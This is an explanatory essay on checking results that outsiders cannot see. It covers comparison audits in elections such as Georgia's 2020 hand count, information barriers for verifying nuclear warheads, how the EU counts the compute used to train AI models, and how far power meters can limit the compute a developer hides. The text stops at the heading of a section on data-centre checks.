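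Observers of a comparison audit also have to check that the records of how each ballot was read add up to the announced result, because otherwise the audit doesn't test that result. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) points out that observers can't tell whether a comparison audit stopped too early unless officials disclose the records for the ballots they audited. Officials must also finalize the records before drawing the sample, since otherwise they could edit each record to match the ballot. Merced's machines could not report how they had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student, Kai Wang, used his own software to read scanned images of all 7,120 ballots. The auditors posted his readings on a website before they began, so anyone could check that the readings did not change. All 198 ballots in the sample matched his readings, and his totals gave the same winners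 as the official count.

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) addresses a problem with polling-station scanners, which drop ballots into a bin in no particular order to protect secrecy. Even if each ballot carries a printed number, finding a particular one means going through half the batch on average. Fuller and colleagues propose that auditors instead pull out any ballot at random and look up its number in the file. But an attacker could print the same number on several ballots. These would all match one honest record, leaving room in the file for false records that belong to no ballot and that drawing ballots could never reveal. The method therefore needs a second statistical test, for repeated numbers.

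Fuller and colleagues also want to reduce the work of making the manifest. Errors in it about as large as the margin can void the risk limit, but in their model, making it accurate takes 95 to 99 per cent of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. They suggest estimating the size of each batch, for example by weight, and then counting a sample of batches by hand to test the machine's figures. For a 3-point race in California, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times quicker, but outsiders would have to take a third statistical argument on trust.

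An onlooker at a comparison audit is in roughly this position:

| Step | What she can see or do herself | What she has to take on trust unless she is a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Count the ballots in a box | How accurate the list needs to be |
| Seed | Watch the dice and write down the digits | That nobody could predict which ballots the formula would pick |
| Retrieval | Count down to the 24th ballot in the second batch | Nothing |
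| Reading | Look at the marks on the paper | Nothing |
| Comparison | Hold the ballot next to its record | That no two ballots share a record |
| Stopping | Redo the sum on a calculator | That the rule really limits the risk to 5 per cent |

The right-hand column would probably trouble the German constitutional court, but it is the easier column to delegate, because a statistician anywhere in the world can check the formula years later, and her client can ask a second statistician. But someone has to watch in person as the auditors retrieve the ballots, because, as Ottoboni and colleagues point out, there is no obvious way to verify after the audit that they pulled the right ones.

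### When the paper is wrong

If someone has stuffed a ballot box, a hand count will include the fraudulent ballots in its total. Critics of election audits often make this point, and the inventors of risk-limiting audits agree. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, such an audit "might be mere theater".

Before sampling the ballots, auditors do a compliance audit, which checks whether the rules for protecting the ballots were good enough and whether officials followed them. They can inspect seals and storage logs, trace who had custody of each box, and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) uses the term "evidence-based elections" for the combination of the compliance audit and the ballot-sampling audit. The compliance audit can itself depend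 on software. If a polling station keeps its list of voters only on a tablet, Rivest notes, the number of people recorded as voting depends on the tablet's software, and so does any check that uses that number.

Compliance audits are also much harder to observe than dice rolls. A citizen who inspects a seal still can't guard the warehouse for two weeks, so for most of the chain of custody she depends on officials' logs.

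Keeping paper ballots secure doesn't help if they were wrong when voters cast them. Many American voters use ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the choices made on a touchscreen. Rivest counted such systems as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would read the printout. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* disputes this, on the grounds that most voters evidently don't. A voter who does spot a mistake can ask for a new ballot, but nobody can tell whether the voter or the device made the mistake. An audit would then show who won according to the printouts, which may not be the candidate voters chose on the touchscreens.

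*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) defends the devices and proposes testing them during voting. Auditors would enter a prepared set of votes and check what the device prints. In the paper's example, a jurisdiction with 52 early-voting centres would run 500 tests, less than one a day at each centre during early voting. Together with a running count of the ballots that voters reject, the tests would limit how many votes malicious software could change without detection. The proposal takes little work and is worth trying, but if the real margin is smaller than the one the tests were designed for, they can't rule out a changed outcome. Rivest's worry about an accomplice who signals to the machine also still applies. Voters who can use a pen can avoid the dispute by marking the paper themselves.

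### Georgia's count of five million ballots

A 2019 Georgia law required a risk-limiting audit of one contest after the 2020 general election. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state, chose the presidential race because of its national significance, according to Good Morning America. The machine count put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by about 0.3 percentage points. With a margin that small, the polling formula calls for sampling more than 600,000 ballots on average. The Carter Center, a non-profit that observes elections, explains that fetching so many individual ballots would have been more work than counting all of them, so the counties did a full count.

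VotingWorks helped to run the audit and published the results in its *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), so it was partly reporting on its own work. Between 11 and 19 November, audit boards in all of Georgia's 159 counties sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots in 41,881 batches. They found 2,475,141 votes for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump. The total vote differed from the machine count by about 5,300 votes, or 0.1053 per cent. Biden's lead shrank by 496 votes to 12,284, a change of 0.0099 per cent of the votes. No county's margin changed by more than 0.73 per cent.

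VotingWorks compares these figures with the 1 to 1.5 per cent it expected from human error, based on earlier research. The comparison makes the counting look a little more accurate than it was, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a statewide total. Still, if scanner errors had created Biden's lead, it would be very hard to explain why a hand count of five million ballots came within 500 votes of it.

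Onlookers needed almost no technical knowledge to follow the tally, and they did not have to trust a sampling formula. The Carter Center (2021), whose observers had watched it, praised its transparency and said that it should increase confidence in the state's elections. The losing side's leaders rejected it anyway. NTD reported at the time that Trump's campaign disputed the result. After a third count, by machine, both of Georgia's outgoing Republican senators backed a challenge to the electoral votes in Congress, and the chair of the state party supported lawsuits to overturn the result, according to the radio station KALW. In January 2021, Trump called Raffensperger and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes.

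These people had strong reasons to reject any count that Trump lost, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what his 2.46 million Georgia voters thought of the tally. Learning that would have required surveying the same voters before and after the tally.

Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, sees no evidence that the announced outcome was either wrong or right. Raffensperger had maintained that the hand tally and the machine recount proved the results accurate and showed that "no votes were flipped", but they could not prove that. People who voted in person in Georgia used ballot-marking devices, and if a device had printed the wrong name, the scanners and the audit boards would both have counted it. The tally is good evidence that the scanners read the paper correctly, but whether the paper matched voters' choices depends on how many voters read it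 and how well the counties looked after it.

Georgia still audits its elections, now by counting a random selection of whole batches of ballots and comparing the subtotals with the machine count. In 2024, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy*, 2024). This method is easy to explain but requires a lot of counting. In the 2022 audit, of a race with a 9-point margin, counties counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that ONEAudit, a more complicated method, would have needed about 1,300. That would have saved the counties a great deal of work, but sceptical Georgians would have had to accept that 1,300 cards were enough for the whole state.

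## Inspecting nuclear warheads with equipment both sides can trust

If a country promises to dismantle a hundred nuclear warheads, its rival will want to know that the objects being dismantled are real warheads. The country cannot prove this by showing what is inside them, the way an election official can settle an argument by holding up a ballot. The amounts and arrangement of plutonium and uranium inside a warhead are among its owner's most closely guarded secrets. If the inspector's country has no nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the owner from revealing these details.

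Warheads give off radiation that an inspector can measure without opening the container. The energies of the gamma rays depend on the material emitting them. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that a rival could use a full measurement to work out the warhead's design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to build devices that take the full measurement but show the inspector only whether the object passed.

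### One light for two suspicious parties

Such a device is known as an information barrier. The host fears that a faulty or doctored device might store or transmit the radiation data. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it, perhaps with a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the box. The host's check that no secrets can get out is called certification, and the inspector's check that the light reflects a real measurement is called authentication.

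These checks conflict. After an inspection, the inspector would like to take the device apart, but the host will want to keep it because it has handled secret data. Kütt and Glaser write that in thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides.

The parties also have to agree on what the device should look for. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, but an object can have those properties without being a warhead. A template test compares the object with a reference warhead, which the inspector might choose at random from those mounted on missiles. The template test is more specific, but somebody has to store the reference measurement, which is secret.

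Building several copies of the device eases the conflict between host and inspector. Suppose the two sides agree on a design and the host builds ten. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host can allow this because those nine have never been near a warhead. If the host rigged one device, the inspector has only a 1 in 10 chance of using it, and if the host rigged two or more, at least one will go to the inspector's laboratory.

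This only works if the laboratory can recognise a rigged device. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya's proposal for monitoring AI data centres, mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of trace chemicals in the silicon. The change was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

### Torland and Luvania

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first joint research on this problem between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a fictional country whose inspectors were invited to watch Torland dismantle an "Odin" bomb. The radioactive part of the bomb was a piece of cobalt-60, which the UK government says allowed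 the teams to discuss everything freely.

The two countries designed an information barrier together and each built one. Hoibraten (2011) lists the design rules, which include keeping the barrier as simple as possible and using cheap commercial parts. A detector passed its readings to an electronic unit, which lit a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red one if it didn't. The unit then deleted the data. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could take the removed one away to check. Afterwards they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data. The barrier worked all four times it was used.

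Torland supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. To stop Torland from swapping the seals on doors and containers, the inspectors added glitter set in glue. They photographed the random pattern and later compared that photograph with a new one. The method worked well, although some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what their report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. But they had only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment, so the exercise skipped the hardest part. The inspectors had good evidence that the same item had gone through the whole process, but they could not establish that it was an Odin bomb to begin with, because the green light showed only that it contained the right material.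 The exercise did not solve this problem, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem.

A second exercise in 2010, at a British nuclear weapons site, went less smoothly. The countries had swapped roles, and the hosts had been told to put security first. According to the two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the seals and the detector would work, or whether the hosts could fool the detector, and they failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy.

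The 2015 paper makes a distinction similar to O'Neill's between trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, and confidence, which rests on evidence, including evidence that you would notice cheating. The paper warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. This may have happened in 2009, when the teams became friendlier as they worked. Britain and Norway are also allies, so their exercises show little about how rivals would behave. Hoibraten's slides describe an information barrier as only as good as the trust the parties place in it. Acceptance does depend on that trust, but a rigged barrier that both sides trusted would be worse than having none.

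In 2012 the team tested a later version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then modified it to improve its accuracy. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, to see which would be easier to authenticate. Assembly code is much closer to the instructions the chip carries out. In 2015 they still described the device as a research tool.

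### A detector built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser thought the electronics were the basic problem. Designers of earlier barriers had usually promised simplicity, but one American system needed five computers and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions.

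An inspector has a realistic chance of checking a chip like the 6502. Enthusiasts have photographed it at high resolution and worked out its complete circuit, and others have built a working copy from individual transistors. The chip is so slow, and the program so short (about 4,000 bytes, or roughly two pages of text), that there is little room for hidden functions. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the chip to defeat a warhead detector designed forty years later, whereas a government could plausibly tamper with a chip it knew was meant for one.

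When a gamma ray hits the detector's crystal, it produces a flash of light, which the detector turns into an electrical pulse. The more energy the ray deposits, the higher the pulse. The computer sorts 262,144 pulses by height, which takes two or three minutes at the rate expected in a real inspection. It then groups them into 12 broad bins and compares the count in each bin, M, with the count for the reference object, T:

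χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T

A bin that should contain 20,000 pulses adds 0.5 to the score if it contains 20,100, and 50 if it contains 21,000. Chance alone should give a total score of about 12. A low score means the object matches the reference.

Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the reference object and made the fake by adding a weak caesium-137 source. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. In another test, the device measured a radiation spectrum essentially as well as a modern detector system. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 but call this arbitrary. The parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate it, since a generous pass mark lets more fakes through and a strict one rejects genuine warheads that differ slightly in age or manufacture.

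These were small laboratory sources, and a warhead would be a harder test. An inspector would also have to confirm that the chip really was an old 6502, which Kütt and Glaser hoped could be done with X-ray microscopy or by establishing its age. The old processor does all the calculation, but two new circuit boards power the detector and turn its pulses into numbers, so a rigged board could feed the processor false numbers. Kütt and Glaser have published the designs of both boards, but the inspector still has to check that the boards match the designs.

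*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an even simpler device with no digital electronics. It consists of about 500 parts, such as resistors and capacitors, each around a centimetre in size. Most citizens still couldn't tell whether either device works, but the experts they rely on would have far less to check.

### Measuring without recording the secret

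Glaser had already proposed a different solution with Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston in 2014. Their test, based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography, avoids recording the secret that an information barrier would record and then hide.

The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors. Denser parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count before the test. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 800 to another, the host starts them at 700 and 200, so that both finish at about 1,000. The inspector already knew to expect that number at every detector, so seeing it reveals nothing about the design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector finishes at 1,200, and the inspector can tell that the object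 isn't a genuine warhead.

A dishonest host might choose the detectors' starting counts so that a fake warhead passes. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host who has adjusted one set to suit a fake has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. After five rounds with fresh sets, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

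The final counts contain no secret, so the inspector can study them freely. The detectors can work without electronics, using droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. But a diplomat who could follow "green means plutonium" may struggle to see why a blank picture proves anything, particularly when the host has secretly set the detectors. The test also needs a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, so it doesn't solve the initialization problem. A later laboratory demonstration compared arrangements of metal cubes.

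### Treaties that relied on counting

Information barriers and the zero-knowledge test have been used only in laboratories and exercises. The treaties that cut the American and Soviet arsenals used much simpler checks, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and the later START I and New START, inspectors mainly counted things and measured their length.

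START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. If the number was eight, fifty missiles counted as 400 warheads, even if some carried fewer. Anyone who knew how many missiles there were could calculate the total, but the rules were complex and the total could differ from the real number of warheads. New START dropped these rules, and inspectors counted the warheads on actual missiles. This was easier to understand, but inspectors had to be at the base to check it.

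The host could cover the warheads during the count. Inspectors could accept this because the treaty set a maximum, so a cheating host would want to show too few warheads and would gain nothing by adding dummies. Under a dismantlement agreement, a cheating host would want to pass off dummies as warheads, so inspectors would need the elaborate devices.

Each side declared its missiles base by base. Baker points out that inspectors can then expose a false figure by visiting one base, whereas they would need to know about many bases to disprove a single national total. Kenya's published polling-station forms had the same advantage.

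Inspectors sometimes needed instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. To address suspicions about equipment under START I, the host typically supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and examined the rest, and the inspectors could test it against known standards.

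Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, though this record would not include a violation that nobody discovered. An earlier system failed when Iraq came close to building a weapon in secret nuclear facilities while international inspectors concentrated on the ones governments had declared. Even under the stricter rules that followed, inspectors depend on tips from intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, and outsiders can't check how the agencies got their information.

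### From warheads to chips

Baker concludes that with enough preparation, checking a treaty on large AI training runs need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done. Governments have let foreign inspectors near their secrets, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. But Baker's preparations include a secure, affordable way to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them. That is a demanding requirement, because the nuclear successes came from counting and measuring objects, while finding out what a chip did with secret data is more like identifying a warhead through a closed container, which no treaty has required inspectors to do with an information barrier.

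In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. One of their schemes needs special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, so it too depends on equipment that both sides trust. Cankaya considers such joint trust so difficult to achieve that his design has each side check the other's processors with its own.

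Counting chips would be simpler, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips don't give off radiation that a border guard could detect. A count also reveals little about how people use the chips. A banned missile breaks a treaty by existing, but the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work within a day. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Hickey, inspired by the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. START I similarly required different types of missile to have distinguishing features, but a missile's length is much harder to change than the program on a chip.

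*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* observes that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI safety audits have no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Britain and Norway could build a device to detect plutonium because physicists agree on what plutonium's radiation looks like. Experts have not agreed on what a dangerous model looks like from the inside, so two rival governments could trust every component of a testing device and still disagree about which models should pass.

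## Counting the compute used to train an AI model

Although experts disagree about what makes a model dangerous, they largely agree on how to calculate the number of operations used to train one. There are two standard methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the machines that trained it. Both calculations are short enough to do on a phone, but the hard part for an outsider is getting the inputs.

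### Two calculations that should agree

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the model uses each of its parameters (essentially its weights) in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The total is therefore

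training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a slightly larger model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which matters more as passages get longer. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count, so somebody who knows just the total size will get too high a figure.

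The other calculation ignores the model and looks at the chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Suppose 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is well below 100 per cent because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is again 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

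Utilisation is also the hardest of these inputs to guess. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research organisation fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. At 30 per cent, the same chips would do 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 65 days, and at 50 per cent they would do 4.5 × 10^25. Even if an outsider knew exactly how many chips were used and for how long, their highest estimate of the total would be 1.7 times their lowest.

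She would rarely know even that much:

| Input | What an outsider can usually find out |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | A rough figure, if the company has announced the size of its cluster |
| Peak speed | The exact figure from the chip maker's data sheet, if she knows the chip and the number format |
| Time | Seldom disclosed, but two to four months is usual for the largest models |
| Utilisation | Nothing, unless the developer reports it |
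| Parameters | The exact figure if the developer has published the model, otherwise a guess |
| Training tokens | Only what the developer chooses to say |

The number format matters because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Many can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can double the compute estimate.

### What counts towards the total in the EU

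The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft and other cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

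Developers may use either formula, or any other method, if in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They report the figure to two significant digits and describe how they estimated it. They should make the first estimate before the main training run begins, and if the model will exceed the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

The 30 per cent margin is generous. In the example above, 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 are each 25 per cent away from 3.6 × 10^25, so a developer that did not know whether its utilisation was 30, 40 or 50 per cent could report the middle figure and comply. All three figures are far above the threshold, so the choice between them does not affect whether the developer must report. But a developer could carefully estimate 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and report nothing when it had actually used 1.17 × 10^25,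 which is above it.

The guidelines' general rule is that developers count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The exceptions take longer to explain:

| Developers count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's weights, including later rounds | Tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating artificial training data that only they have, including data they threw away | Generating artificial data that anyone can get |
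| The training of any earlier model whose weights they built into the new one | The training of a "parent" model whose behaviour the new one learned to imitate |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Helper models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Operations that chips repeat to save memory |

These rules settle two of the disputes that a threshold alone leaves unresolved. Repeated operations don't count, and a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting up a run, because the European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model.

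Other choices are harder to defend to an outsider. If a developer trains a huge model and then trains a small one to imitate it, the small model's total omits the compute used to train the huge one, though much of the small model's ability came from it. That compute is left out because the huge model has its own total and may itself exceed the threshold. Still, two models with the same official figure may owe their abilities to very different amounts of compute. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition also gives developers a reason to design their training around it.

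The final calculation is simple arithmetic, but it depends on definitions that few people outside the industry could apply. The arithmetic was also simple in Oakland's school board election, where the mistake was in how the software treated a blank first choice.

### Who can check the figure

The Commission can demand the documents behind an estimate, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so a member of the public can't redo the calculation even if the Commission can.

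Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations and compare them, whereas the guidelines call for only one. Comparison would catch careless errors, but the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the reporting is honest. Erben and colleagues would therefore treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation only when it exceeds a factor of about ten. They also concede that comparing a developer's own numbers won't expose fraud. If a false report halves both the number of tokens and the number of days, the two totals still match.

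A regulator could go further and ask for the chips' own logs, but these would be unmanageable for a cluster of 100,000 chips, where something breaks about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole run instead. This is practical, but the developer calculates the averages, and the regulator has no subtotals to check against other evidence.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. These records are the best evidence on the list because they come from somebody other than the developer. They give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. They are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer are close partners or the same firm. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe,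 and the Commission would need another government's help to get their records.

Everyone else has to rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, and otherwise estimates them from the hardware used. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer had disclosed that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed that the model was trained with 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, and that the chips ran at 30 per cent of that peak. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Anyone can repeat this calculation and object to either assumption, which the EU's procedure does not allow.

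When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it draws a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score. Epoch AI did this for eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its estimates. If a developer has found a more efficient way to train, the method overestimates the compute it used. Epoch AI tries to reduce this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but developers keep their efficiency secret too.

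Epoch AI gives each estimate a label that indicates its 90 per cent range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If Epoch AI gave some model a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range would run from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so even its most certain kind of estimate would not settle whether the model was over the EU's threshold. Such estimates are good for following trends and noticing implausible declarations, but they could not support a fine.

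### Is a crude threshold worth having?

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 critique that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, that small models often beat larger ones, and that neither the EU's threshold nor the 10^26 in a 2023 American executive order had a clear scientific basis. Developers can also make a finished model perform better by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training total.

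Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They defend the threshold as a filter that picks out the ten or twenty most advanced models for a closer look. Developers can tell roughly whether a model will cross it before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. The threshold also spares small firms, because reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, according to an estimate they cite. A spending threshold would work similarly, but regulators would have to decide whose salaries to include and adjust for falling chip prices. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests.

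The EU's threshold of 10^25 now covers more than ten or twenty models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because 10^25 would catch too many. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which mainly shows how hard such forecasting is. A threshold of 10^26 would soon cover many models too. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

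Lowering a compute threshold makes it harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smaller sites can then hold enough compute for a violation, and these are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources and concentrating on large sites, Epoch AI located the buildings that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could name the owners of 15.7 million of those chips.

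The threshold is crude but seems good enough for the EU's purpose, because crossing it brings extra duties and mistakes can be corrected. The Commission may designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a developer above it may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Counting errors would be a bigger problem for a treaty that banned training runs above a certain size. One government might report a run at 0.9 of the limit while its rival calculated 1.2, and both could be applying the formulas honestly. The parties could set the limit below the level they actually fear, but the gap would have to be larger than the counting error.

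### What a power meter can show

Erben and colleagues suggest energy use as a third estimate, alongside the other two. Every operation uses some energy, so it seems that we should be able to work out the number of operations from the electricity used. A meter on the power cable is about the simplest physical check available. It sits outside the computers, so the company's software can't change the reading.

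An energy meter shows only the total energy a chip has used, which isn't enough to count its operations because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. A thousand joules could therefore power 51 trillion operations or nearly 1,300 trillion. The total also depends on the chip's voltage and on the power it draws when it isn't calculating.

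Kimpson and colleagues studied how much undeclared computation a company could hide if it set out to deceive the auditor. Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the auditor can't rule out from the power reading, divided by the most that the machine could have computed in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the auditor can't rule out undeclared work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity.

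Two things limit β. Extra work uses energy, and it also has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. The energy limit is

(E_high − E_low) / (e × C),

where E_high and E_low are the most and least energy that the declared work might honestly have taken, e is the least energy an extra operation can cost, and C is the machine's capacity. β is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

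The worst case for the auditor comes when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. By Kimpson and colleagues' figures, an A100 doing only that work might draw anywhere from about 204 to 388 watts. A reading of 388 watts would therefore look honest even if up to 184 of those watts had gone to undeclared work. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest energy they allow for, 184 watts would power 361 trillion extra operations per second. That is 1.16 times the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 works twice as fast in 8-bit numbers as in the 16-bit numbers of the declared work.

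The figure of 1.16 is a pessimistic ceiling. It is calculated with every uncertain quantity at its worst value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The operations that used 0.51 picojoules each were multiplications of zeros, which produce nothing useful. If the auditor can assume that undeclared work would use 16-bit numbers, as serious training very probably would, the ceiling falls to 0.66. But the ceiling could be higher than 1.16 if the meter is imperfect, or if the auditor has no separate way to confirm that the declared work ran in the declared format.

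On a second A100, Kimpson and colleagues also compared honest runs with runs that used the same total energy but included undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without the auditor's test detecting it. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The auditor can bring the ceiling down if she knows more:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Ceiling on β |
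|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from rerunning it on her own chips | 0.34 |
| Also that undeclared operations cost at least as much as those in two pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was loaded and running throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

Each line depends on the ones above it. The rerun helps only if the auditor knows the clock speed at which the company's chip was running, because clock speed affects the voltage. No method of observing it is ready for use, and β stays near 1 without that information. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that her chips and the company's differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation. They found that three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 or 3 per cent, but they did not compare different kinds of chip, and a gap of 0.2 picojoules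 would raise 0.34 to about 0.54. The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, which the auditor can't measure. The assumption is reasonable if she is worried about language models like the one they tested, but Kimpson and colleagues say it is not a general law about useful work.

All these figures come from single chips of one model. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory, but an auditor would want to avoid relying on it. A meter on the cable would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would make β larger. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre.

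If a power reading is higher than the declared work could explain, something is wrong with the declaration. If it is within the honest range, an auditor can write that it is consistent with the declaration, but not that it confirms it. The reading could miss a lot of undeclared work, because β is a share of everything the machines could do, which is more than the declared work. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example could have done 9 × 10^25 operations in 65 days at full speed. If a β of 0.41 applied to them, the auditor could not rule out another 3.7 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the whole declared run. At 0.059, she could not rule out another 5 × 10^24, about half the EU's threshold.

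## Checking data centres with network taps and repeated computation

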